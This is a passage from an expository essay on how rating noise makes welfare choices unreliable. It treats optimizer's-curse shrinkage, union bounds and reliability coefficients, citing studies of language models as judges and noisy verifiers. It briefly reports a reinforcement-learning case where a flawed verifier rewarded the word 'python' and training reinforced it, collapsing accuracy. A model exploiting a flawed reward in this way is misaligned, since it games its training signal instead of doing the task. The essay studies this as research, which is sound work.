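Such a fit can't supply σ for the care home, because the fitted variance describes how a model's choices scatter around its own average. A model that consistently undervalued outings could have a tiny variance and still be badly wrong. The units are also arbitrary, since doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets σ to 1 for every item, which makes the noise the unit of the scale, so a σ of 1 in that fit doesn't show whether ratings are off by one point of welfare.

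An even split of choices can also arise without random error. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret "always pick the first" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turned these answers into an even split and made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

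Indifference does not explain every preference for a position. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models compared chatbot answers and could declare a tie. In 4,000 comparisons, the two answers were identical. On these, the DeepSeek and Qwen models declared a tie at least 95.8% of the time, but a Nemotron model did so only 42.3% of the time and strongly favoured the first position. Since it could have declared a tie, this preference looks like bias. Such a bias can hide a real preference. If it outweighs the difference between two options, in both orders the model picks whichever comes first, and averaging the two results gives an even split.

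Leaving out a neutral answer can also create apparent preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another. Without a neutral answer, its choices produced a ranking of countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could answer "No preference", it did so for every pair. A very slight leaning could produce both results, but a utilitarian who counts everyone equally would regard the true margin as zero and the ranking as an artefact.

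Some models' choices also don't fit any single ranking with noise around it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven openly available models repeated comparisons, including dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Their statistical test assumes equal noise for every item, which Mazeika's model does not require, so failing the test does not refute that model. The cycle is harder to reconcile with Mazeika's model, because there the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, so three outcomes cannot each beat the next in a circle. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent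 rankings. Such cycles seem to be rare in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues found them in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models they tested.

Even if choices fitted the model perfectly, their noise might differ from the noise in ratings. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models human choices and valuations with separate error distributions, and doing the same seems sensible here. Estimating σ for a welfare rater requires collecting its ratings and comparing them with a trustworthy standard.

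### Errors that are not bell-shaped

Thurstone defined the scale of excellence by spacing it so that impressions would be normally distributed, and therefore did not have to assume that they were. A utilitarian procedure cannot space its scale this way, because stretching part of the welfare scale to make the errors normal would change the sums of welfare.

The central limit theorem gives a different justification for the bell curve. The sum of many independent errors is close to normal even when the individual errors are not, provided that a few of them don't dominate the sum. This applies when many people are rated separately, but not when the ratings share a misconception or when one rating is multiplied by 1,000.

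Without any assumption about shape, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality still limits the chance of a reversal, provided that the errors average zero. Take any number t that is zero or more. If e is at or below −Δ, then (t − e)² is at least (t + Δ)². The average of (t − e)² is t² + s², and a quantity that is never negative can reach a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. So

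p ≤ (s² + t²) / (Δ + t)²

The right-hand side is smallest when t = s²/Δ, which gives

p ≤ s² / (s² + Δ²)

For the care home this limit is 8/17, or 47%, compared with a 14% chance from the normal formula. The worst case is an unusual rater whose errors favour the outing by just over 3 points in 47% of runs and favour the sitting room by about 2.7 points in the rest. If the errors are symmetric and small errors are more common than large ones, a sharper inequality limits the chance of a reversal to 19%.

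| Assumption about the error in the difference | Highest chance of a reversal at σ = 1 | Tolerance for a 5% limit | Tolerance for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 19% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Any shape | 47% | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The assumption matters most when the limit is strict. Other shapes can also produce fewer reversals than the normal formula predicts. Suppose that a rater gets the difference exactly right in 90% of runs and is otherwise off by 8.9 points, equally often in each direction. Its s is again 2.83, but it reverses only 5% of choices. Halving the size of its errors would halve s but prevent no reversals, because an error of 4.5 points is still larger than the margin.

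### Ties on coarse scales

Language models' ratings also don't follow a smooth bell curve. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that model scores for texts bunch at whole numbers and at the midpoint of the scale. This bunching can make two totals equal, in which case the choice has to be based on something other than the ratings.

Suppose the care-home rater has the usual σ = 1 noise but rounds each rating to a whole number. The outing then wins outright in about 12% of runs, and the totals tie in another 8%. If a coin toss breaks ties, the chance of a reversal is about 16%. If ties always go to the cheaper plan, the chance is about 20% when the outing is cheaper and 12% when the other plan is. This rule also breaks every tie the same way, so you can't detect its effect from disagreement between re-runs.

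A coarse enough scale produces ties without any random error. A rater that writes 1 for a gain and 0 for anything else gives both plans a total of 3. If it also writes −1 for a loss, the sitting room's total falls to 2 and the outing wins.

Ties are common when each option gets only one score. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas the reference scores tied in 16.1%. When GPT-5 was asked to directly compare answers that it had scored equally but whose reference scores differed, it was right 78.5% of the time. A total of many ratings will tie less often than a single score, but a procedure that gives each policy one overall rating doesn't get this reduction in ties.

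Finer rating scales reduce ties but still leave many, because models don't use all the scores equally. Gondara and colleagues found that between 74.7% and 99.6% of scores on a 0–100 scale were multiples of five, depending on the model. Scores tied as often as they would have if the models had used only 7 to 10 levels equally. Answers tied for the best score on 40% to 47% of prompts, compared with 60% to 66% on a five-point scale and 77% to 78% when the models could only accept or reject an answer.

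## What changes with many options or unequal noise?

The formula Φ(−Δ/s) gives the chance of a reversal between two options when you know the true margin. A care home would normally consider more than two plans, some with noisier totals than others, and would see only the observed margins.

### Several rivals

Suppose the home also considers a weekly music session, which affects the same four residents and has a true total of 9, like the outing. The sitting room is still best by 3 points, but noise now reverses the choice if it puts either alternative's estimated total above the sitting room's.

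The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

chance of a reversal ≤ sum over all rivals j of Φ(−Δⱼ/sⱼ)

where Δⱼ is the best option's margin over rival j and sⱼ is the noise of that difference. Statisticians call this the union bound. Each of the two rivals contributes 14.4%, so the chance of a reversal is at most 29%. A distant rival adds almost nothing. A plan with a true total of 3, for example, would trail by 9 points and add less than 0.1%.

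The actual chance with two rivals is 23%, because both comparisons contain the sitting room's error. In a run where the errors lower its total from 12 to 8, each rival has a 69% chance of beating it. Often both do, and the sum then counts one reversal twice. Shi, Peng and Tuffin make the same criticism of the bound in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation* (2024), which studies how to find the best of several options by simulation.

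In the table, every rival has a true total of 9 and four independent ratings. The last column gives, to two decimal places, the largest rating noise at which the bound guarantees at most 5% reversals.

| Rivals | Sum of pairwise chances at σ = 1 | Actual chance at σ = 1 | Tolerance for a 5% limit, from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 29% | 23% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 43% | 30% | 0.50 |
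| 9 | 130% | 49% | 0.42 |

With nine rivals at σ = 1, the sum exceeds 100%, so it is useless. It works better when reversals are rare, because two rivals then seldom overtake the best option in the same run. Going from one rival to nine lowers the tolerance by only about a third, because the tail of the bell curve thins out quickly.

The last column comes from dividing the permitted 5% equally among the rivals. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (De Heide, 2026) explains why this division makes sense even though only one option can be best. The statement "the sitting room is best" contains a separate claim about each rival, and an error about any of them is enough to reject it. A test that considers all the totals together can do better than the union bound because it can account for errors the comparisons share.

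### The optimizer's curse

The winning plan's estimate tends to be higher than its true total, even when that plan is the right choice. In the second invented run, the sitting room won with an estimate of 12.6, but its true total is 12. In the first run, the outing won with an estimate of 10.8 and a true total of 9. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the winner's estimate is too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased.

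Their simplest example has three options with true values of zero and independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The errors in the care home's totals have a standard deviation of 2, so if it chose among three equally good plans, it would overestimate the winner by 1.7 points on average.

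Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers unequal options too:

- The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, or it would not have won.
- The winner's true value is at most the best option's true value.
- So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. That second excess averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased.

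The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent. For two options with normal errors, the winning estimate exceeds the chosen option's true value by an average of s times the height of the standard bell curve at Δ/s. For the sitting room and the outing, this excess is 0.64 points. Over many such choices, the winning estimate would average 12.2, while the true value of the chosen plans would average 11.6.

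The curse weakens as the options move apart, because the best option then wins more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the original paper understated the excess. These are the figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction:

| Separation Δ, with noise of 1 in each estimate | Best option wins | Average excess of the winning estimate |
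|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

At zero separation all three options are equally good, so each has a 33% chance of winning. The simulation also tests the union bound. At Δ = 1 the pairwise chances add up to 32%, while the actual error rate is 27%. At Δ = 2 both are about 8%.

Errors that raise or lower every total equally don't add to the curse, because they have no influence on which option wins.

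If the home has already decided to fund one of the plans, it only needs to know which is best, and an inflated estimate doesn't by itself make the choice a bad one. The inflation matters if the home also asks whether the winning plan is worth the money. Suppose the same money could buy 12 points of welfare elsewhere. The winning estimate averages 12.2, so the winning plan looks like the better use of the money, but the chosen plans deliver an average of only 11.6.

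Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, tested corrections for the curse in simulated experiments with two treatments. They recommend using the uncorrected averages to choose between treatments. They recommend a correction when predicting how well the chosen treatment will perform, unless the treatments differ greatly. Observations of both treatments were equally noisy in their simulations, but when one estimate is much noisier than another, a correction can also improve the choice.

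### Noisier options

The garden path, action C, is as good as the outing, with a true total of 9, but the procedure adds up ten ratings for it instead of four, so its total has noise of √10 ≈ 3.16 rather than 2. The larger noise makes the garden path beat the sitting room more often in a direct comparison, in 21% of runs compared with 14% for the outing.

The effect grows with the number of options. Among ten equally good options, nine with noise of 1 and one with noise of 3, the noisy one comes first in about 31% of runs, compared with 10% if all were equally noisy. It comes last equally often. School rankings show the same pattern at the top. Of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected, according to figures that Arbuzov (2026) cites in *Decision System Engineering*. Averages over fewer pupils are noisier, so small schools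 are more likely to reach the extremes.

A very accurate estimate has the opposite effect, making an option less likely to be chosen. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its value exactly. That bidder makes the highest estimate only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same can happen to the status quo in a welfare procedure. If the value of changing nothing were known exactly and compared with noisy estimates of nine new plans that were no better, the procedure would recommend a change almost every time.

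With only two equally good options and symmetric errors, each wins half the time, even if one estimate is much noisier than the other. If one option is truly better, it loses more often when its estimate is noisier. But when many options are close together, a high estimate from a noisy source deserves suspicion, as does a policy's high total when it comes from multiplying one rating by 1,000.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

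Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the option's true value before anyone rates it. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation ω, and the estimate V has normal error with standard deviation u, the best estimate of the true value is

m + w(V − m), where w = ω² / (ω² + u²)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A precise estimate barely moves toward the prior mean, while a noisy one moves most of the way there. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

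Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution, with m = 0 and ω = 1, and that the procedure has rated two options:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Noise of the estimate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The procedure should choose the second option, although its original estimate is half as large. True values near 3 are rare under this prior, and errors of 2 or 3 points are common for the first option, so most of its high estimate is probably error. The second option has a 73% chance of being better.

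With the right prior, this also removes the optimizer's curse. The adjusted estimate is the average true value of all options that would get such an estimate. Choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate depends only on the estimates, so it doesn't make the chosen option's estimate too high on average.

If all options have the same prior and the same noise, m and w are the same for all of them. Shrinkage then moves each estimate the same fraction of the way towards m, so it can't change their order. In the first run of the care-home example, the totals were 10.0 for the sitting room and 10.8 for the outing. With a prior mean of 8 and ω = 2, the weight is 0.5 and the totals become 9.0 and 9.4. These forecasts are more cautious, but the outing still wins, so the reversal remains.

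Unequal noise doesn't always change the order either, because the weight depends on the ratio of ω to u. The garden path affects ten people instead of four, so its true total may vary more. If the effects on different people are independent and equally variable, ω² and u² both grow in proportion to the number of people. The garden path and the sitting room then have the same weight, and their order stays the same if the prior mean is zero. In that case, it would be a mistake to penalise a plan just for having more ratings.

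### Where does the prior come from?

Ben-Haim raises this as the main difficulty, and small changes to the prior can reverse the choice between the two options in the table. If ω is 2 instead of 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.94 and the adjusted estimates become 1.5 and 1.41, so the first option ranks higher. The ranking switches at ω ≈ 1.87. It also depends on the prior mean. If ω is 1 and the prior mean is 1, both estimates shrink to 1.4, and with any higher mean the first option ranks higher. Someone who expects such actions to do a lot of good may therefore rationally choose differently from someone who expects them to do little.

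Past estimates can help settle the dispute. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is ω² + u², so subtracting the noise variance u² leaves ω². A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, offers a good test case. One box of gold coins has an exact label of 50. Nine other boxes have labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

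The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice alone produce 66.5. That leaves only 5 for true differences, so the weight is about 0.07. The estimate for the box labelled 60 shrinks to 49.4, which makes the exact box the better choice. The nine other boxes actually held 45 coins each.

Shrinkage has also improved estimates from real experiments. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, analysed 167 experiments that had been repeated. Shrinking each estimate with a common prior lowered the average error by 12% compared with the original estimates. Their own method, which shrinks extreme estimates less, lowered it by 21%.

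The milder shrinkage protects against a prior that is too narrow, but it also discounts extreme errors less. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the formula in the 2026 version by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues shrinks both options in the table to about 1.15, which is practically a tie.

An experimenter can calculate noise from the number of people in the trial. A procedure for rating welfare has no sample size to use in this way, and rerunning it can badly understate the noise. Suppose its past estimates have a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from true differences and 4 from error. If three-quarters of the error variance comes from errors that repeat on every run, the variation between runs shows a noise variance of only 1. Someone relying on those reruns would attribute the remaining variance of 4 to true differences. With a prior mean of zero, they would then shrink an estimate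 of 3 to 2.4, when the correct figure is 0.6.

According to the 2026 version, a suitable prior is enough when people test different changes and then choose among them. But if someone tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successes, the analysis must also model this selective reporting. This would apply to a planner who re-ran the rater until the garden path scored well and reported only that run.

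### How sure can you be of an observed margin?

In the care home, a true margin of 3 points produces a reversal in 14% of runs. If the observed lead is 3 points, the true margin could be 1, 5 or −2, so the probability of a reversal need not be 14%. That probability again depends on a prior, this time for the true margin.

Let the prior for the true difference between the two options be normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A mean of zero expresses no initial preference for either option. If d is the observed margin, the true difference has a mean of λd and a standard deviation of s√λ after the ratings, where

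λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The choice is wrong if the true difference is below zero, which has probability

Φ(−λd / (s√λ)) = Φ(−√λ × d/s)

Here are the results for d = 3 and s = 2.83:

| Typical size of true differences | λ | Chance that the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior (all differences equally likely) | 1 | 14% |
| τ = 2s | 0.8 | 17% |
| τ = s | 0.5 | 23% |
| τ = s/2 | 0.2 | 32% |

Only a flat prior lets you put the observed lead into the reversal formula as if it were the true one. Under this prior, a difference of a million points is as plausible as a difference of one point, which is absurd for changes to a care home. If true differences are typically about as large as the noise, the chance of error is 23%. Reducing it to 5% would take an observed lead of 6.6 points, compared with 4.7 under a flat prior.

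With τ = s, the outing's 0.8-point lead in the first run leaves a 42% chance that the sitting room is better. Adding more rivals makes it more likely that the top-rated plan is not the best. If two plans each trail it by 3 points, with independent priors and equal noise, that chance is about 35%.

### Picking a maximum and taking an average

Adding up many ratings partly cancels their independent errors. But picking the option with the highest total favours options with large positive errors, so each extra option is another that could win because of error.

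*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that compared averaging with picking a maximum. The experiment used a small language model, school mathematics problems and a *verifier*, a program that marks answers right or wrong. Hou then reversed 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random and used this noisy verifier for two purposes.

In the first, selection, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and the verifier picked one answer per question. A random answer was correct 20.9% of the time. A perfect verifier raised this to 77.2% and the noisy one to 53.1%, so the noise removed 43% of the attainable gain. With 30% of verdicts reversed, it removed 86%.

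The second was *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a reward. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above their group's average. Training with the exact verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. Two runs with the noisy verifier raised it to 42.1% and 45.9%, so their gains were 91% and 106% of the gain with the exact verifier.

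Noise harms selection more because a single wrongly approved answer can make it fail. Suppose one of 32 answers is correct, and the noisy verifier judges each answer correctly 90% of the time. It approves the correct answer 90% of the time, but also approves about three of the 31 wrong ones. Picking at random among the approved answers therefore finds the correct one only about 27% of the time.

The outcome of training depends on many verdicts, about 20,000 over 80 steps, so their random errors partly cancel. Correct answers still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, 0.9 compared with 0.1. This gap is smaller than with an exact verifier, but the training method largely compensates by rescaling rewards within each group.

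Hou tested one small model on one set of problems, with only one training run for the exact verifier, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other settings. Random noise can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that one model still scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without noise. Another model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence of robustness was misleading because the supposedly noisy data contained correct annotations.

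Averaging protects training much less when errors are systematic. When Hou's verifier checked only the format of an answer, selection gained almost nothing and training kept 16% and 30% of its gain in the two runs. In a more extreme case from Gupta and Joshi, a verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". Training reinforced the use of the word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

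## Why can a reliable rating scale still give an unreliable choice?

The weight w in the shrinkage formula, ω² / (ω² + u²), also serves as the usual measure of how good a rating scale is. If ω² is the variance of the true values in a set of options and u² is the error variance of their scores, psychologists call the same fraction the *reliability coefficient*:

reliability coefficient = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

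It runs from 0, when all the variation in the scores is error, to 1, when none of it is.

Suppose a procedure has scored a few hundred possible plans for care homes, and the plans' true totals have a standard deviation of 6 points. If each total has noise of 2 points, as the totals for the sitting room and the outing do, the reliability coefficient is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9. Most researchers would call that excellent. The procedure still picks the outing over the sitting room in 14% of runs. That figure depends on the 3-point gap between those two plans and is unaffected by the spread of the others.

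### From the coefficient back to points

To recover the noise in points, multiply the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the share that is error:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

For the care-home plans, the noise in each score is √40 × √0.1 = 2. If the errors in two scores are independent, the noise in their difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.83.

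The coefficient must be estimated indirectly because nobody observes the true variance. In *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015) explain that it is normally defined as the correlation between two sets of scores that the same test would produce under the same conditions. One way to estimate it is therefore to test everyone twice. Under this definition, a person's "true score" is their average score over infinitely many independent repetitions, so a bias that repeats every time doesn't count as error. The examples below ignore such bias and use "true" to mean true welfare.

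### What Nunnally wrote about 0.70

Many researchers treat 0.70 as a pass mark for reliability and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, found 40 such citations in eleven journals over five years, and then checked the textbook. Nunnally had recommended 0.70 only for the early stages of research, when a rough instrument saves time, and 0.80 for basic research. Where important decisions depend on a person's exact score, he set a minimum of 0.90 and called 0.95 desirable. He found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted" in such cases, because even at 0.90 the standard error of measurement is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores.

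A choice between two particular plans depends on their exact scores. Judging the precision of those scores requires the standard error, because a reliability coefficient describes a whole group of scores. Sijtsma and van der Ark call it misguided to declare a test precise enough for individuals because its coefficient exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. They therefore reject even Nunnally's stricter figures, which would seem to apply to such a choice.

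The table shows what the cutoffs amount to on a scale where the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are normal:

| Reliability | Standard error of one score | Noise of the difference | True margin needed to keep reversals at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

At Nunnally's minimum reliability of 0.90, two options must differ by at least 7.4 points for the choice between them to be reliable. If true values follow a bell curve, about 42% of randomly chosen pairs are closer together than that.

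In *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, Sijtsma (2009) simulated a short test of twelve good questions with an estimated reliability of 0.87. Two people's scores had to differ by at least 4 of the 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

### Two opposite cases

Suppose each option's total has noise of 1, so s = √2 ≈ 1.41, and the same rater works in two different settings.

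In the first case, the options' true totals have a variance of 19 and the noise in each total has a variance of 1. The reliability coefficient is therefore 19/20 = 0.95, which meets Nunnally's highest standard. Yet when two options' true totals differ by 0.5, the chance of a reversal is Φ(−0.5/1.41), or 36%.

In the second case, the true totals have a variance of only 1, so the reliability coefficient is 1/2 = 0.50, below every cutoff. The two options differ by 3.3 points, so the chance of a reversal is Φ(−3.3/1.41), or 1%.

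Neither pair is typical. If true totals are normally distributed, only about 6% of random pairs in the first setting differ by at most 0.5 points, and about 2% in the second differ by at least 3.3 points. But a procedure has to choose between the options it is given, and close pairs are probably common in practice, since people seldom ask for a careful comparison when one plan is obviously better.

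The reliability coefficient can predict reversals if you also know how large the margin is compared with the spread of true values. Let k be the margin divided by the standard deviation of the true values, and ρ the reliability coefficient. A formula in *Psychometric Tests* (2026) for the chance of ranking two people correctly then gives a chance of reversal of

Φ(−k × √(ρ / (2(1 − ρ))))

In the first setting k is about 0.11, and in the second it is 3.3. A published coefficient supplies ρ but not k.

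### Easy cases raise the coefficient

Because the reliability coefficient divides by the total variance, adding more varied cases can raise it even if no individual score becomes more accurate.

Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, demonstrated this with a simulated medical exam. They gave 10,000 imaginary candidates true marks with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and set the pass mark at 60%. When all the candidates took the exam twice, the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.897. The 1,565 who had passed the first time then took it a third time, and the correlation between their second and third marks was 0.704. The exam was the same and the standard error had hardly changed, at 3.07 points for everyone and 3.18 for those who had passed. But a regulator that required a correlation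 of at least 0.8 would have approved the exam for the full group and rejected it for those who had passed.

Real exams showed the same pattern. British doctors training as hospital physicians must pass one written exam before taking the next, so candidates for the second vary less in ability. From late 2005 to 2008, the first exam had an average reliability of 0.91 and the second 0.83. But the second was more accurate, with a standard error of 2.77 percentage points, compared with 3.25 for the first.

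The same thing could happen in a test of a welfare rater. Suppose the plans care homes seriously consider have true totals with a standard deviation of 2 points. With noise of 2 points in each total, the coefficient is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. If the tester adds terrible plans, such as turning off the heating in winter, and lavish ones that no home could afford, the standard deviation of the true totals might rise to 6 points. The coefficient would then rise to 0.9, but the rater would be no better at choosing between the sitting room and the outing.

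### The reliability of a difference

The procedure chooses by the difference between two scores, and a difference can be much less reliable than either score.

Suppose that many care homes are each considering a sitting room and an outing, and that a rater produces a total for both plans in every home. For simplicity, choose units in which each plan's totals have a standard deviation of 1 across homes. Both sets of totals have a reliability of 0.9. They also have a correlation of 0.8, because in some homes the residents are lonely and would benefit a lot from either plan. The reliability of the difference follows in four steps:

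- Each total has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is true and 0.1 is error.
- The difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The two errors are independent, so they contribute 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of this.
- The remaining 0.2 is true variance, so the reliability of the difference is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Subtracting one total from the other removes most of the true variation, because the two plans share it. The errors are not shared, so they remain in full. For two scores with the same standard deviation, reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and a correlation of r, the general formula is

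(ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

For decades textbooks used this kind of calculation to warn researchers against measuring change by subtracting the score before a treatment from the score after it. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, replied that the usual examples rest on unfavourable assumptions. The examples assume, for instance, that both sets of scores have the same spread, although a treatment often changes it, and that the errors are independent. If the rater tends to overrate or underrate both plans in the same home, the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the errors contribute only 0.1 to the difference's variance of 0.4, and its reliability is 0.75.

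A more basic reply is that an unreliable difference may still be easy to detect. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and find it harder to name blue ink when the word is "red". Experimenters can demonstrate this effect with small groups. Yet when they measure the size of each person's effect twice, the two measurements often correlate weakly, because people differ so little in how strongly the word interferes that noise makes up much of the variation between them. *Beyond classical metrics* points out the extreme case, where everyone changes by the same amount and even a perfect measure has a reliability that is close to zero or undefined.

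The reliability of the difference between the two care-home plans likewise does not depend on how far apart the plans are on average. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. In a home where the sitting room is better by 1 unit, the probability of a reversal is 1.3%. In a home where it is better by only 0.2 units, the probability is 33%. If the sitting room's advantage fell by 0.8 units in every home, the first home's probability of a reversal would rise to 33%, but the reliability of the difference would stay at 0.5.

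The Stroop evidence has limited bearing on a home choosing between two plans, because an experimenter reduces the noise by averaging over many people, while the home has only its own two totals. If the difference between totals is unreliable as a measure, the home can still rely on it, but only when its own difference is large compared with the noise.

### Choosing a rater for many decisions

The coefficient is more useful to someone who will make thousands of choices and wants to know how many will go wrong. Suppose that each choice is between two options drawn at random from a population whose true values follow a bell curve, and that the errors are normal too. The formula for correct ordering in *Psychometric Tests* then implies that

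average chance of a reversal = arccos(√ρ) / π

Each pair of options can be plotted as a point, with the true difference on the horizontal axis and the error in the estimated difference on the vertical axis, each measured in its own standard deviations. The points then spread evenly in all directions around the centre. A reversal occurs when the error has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger than it. These reversals fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(√ρ) out of a full circle of 2π. When ρ = 0.5, errors are typically as large as true differences, so each wedge covers 45 degrees and the procedure reverses a quarter of its choices.

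Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, had derived an equation for converting any correlation into a chance that two measures put a pair in the same order. For example, fathers' and sons' heights had a correlation of 0.40 in data from 1896, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time, according to *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, a teaching note on the method. For reversals, the relevant correlation is the one between scores and true values, which is √ρ. The correlation between two runs is ρ itself, so the same equation also gives the average re-run disagreement, provided that each run has fresh errors:

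| Reliability | Average chance of a reversal | Average re-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 10% |

On the assumptions above, a scale with a coefficient of 0.7 orders about 82% of pairs correctly. The coefficient is easy to misread as the share of pairs ordered correctly, and *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* interprets a closely related coefficient this way.

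These averages include many pairs that are easy to tell apart. At a reliability of 0.9, pairs whose true values are less than half a standard deviation apart make up 28% of all pairs but produce about 83% of the reversals. The procedure gets 31% of choices wrong within that group, three times the average. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a related criticism of how researchers test language models as judges. Standard measures of agreement give every pair equal weight, so verdicts that flip between close items dominate the results. Those flips tend to average out over many comparisons when the aim is to rank many items, but a home choosing once between two close plans doesn't benefit from this averaging.

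For a large number of varied decisions, though, the coefficient is a sensible way to compare raters. Switching from a rater with a reliability of 0.7 to one with 0.9 would prevent about 80 reversals in every thousand choices. The coefficient also avoids a problem with the standard error, which can make a rater look precise just because they compress the scale. Suppose the true totals have a standard deviation of 2. One rater reports them at full size with noise of 1, and another reports them at half size with noise of 0.6. The second has the smaller standard error, but its noise is equivalent to 1.2 points at full size. The coefficients are 0.80 for the first rater and 0.74 for the second, which correctly ranks the first as more reliable.

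This comparison is fair only if both raters have scored the same cases, and those cases should resemble the choices the procedure will be used for. If a committee first removes the weak plans and uses the rater only on a shortlist, the coefficient for all plans will overstate the rater's reliability on that shortlist, just as it did for the candidates who had already passed the medical exam.

### Consistency and absolute agreement

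Researchers also use reliability coefficients to compare a model's scores with human ones, and two versions of the coefficient can give very different results. *Consistency* measures how closely the two sets of scores match in the differences between items, ignoring any constant gap between the sets. *Absolute agreement* also counts that gap as error.

Suppose a person scores three replies 2, 3 and 4, and a model scores them 3, 4 and 5. Consistency is 1, but absolute agreement is 0.67 because the model scores each reply one point higher. Consistency is a stricter test than ranking. If the model scored the replies 1, 3 and 5, the order would match the person's, but consistency would be 0.8 because the model doubles every difference between scores.

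In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) calculated both versions of the coefficient for four language models that judged replies to people seeking mental-health support. The data covered 1,000 conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies from different models. Three people with psychiatric training and the four judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy, guidance and safety. The researchers averaged the scores over conversations before comparing them, so their coefficients measure how well a judge compares the systems that wrote the replies. A coefficient for single replies would probably be lower.

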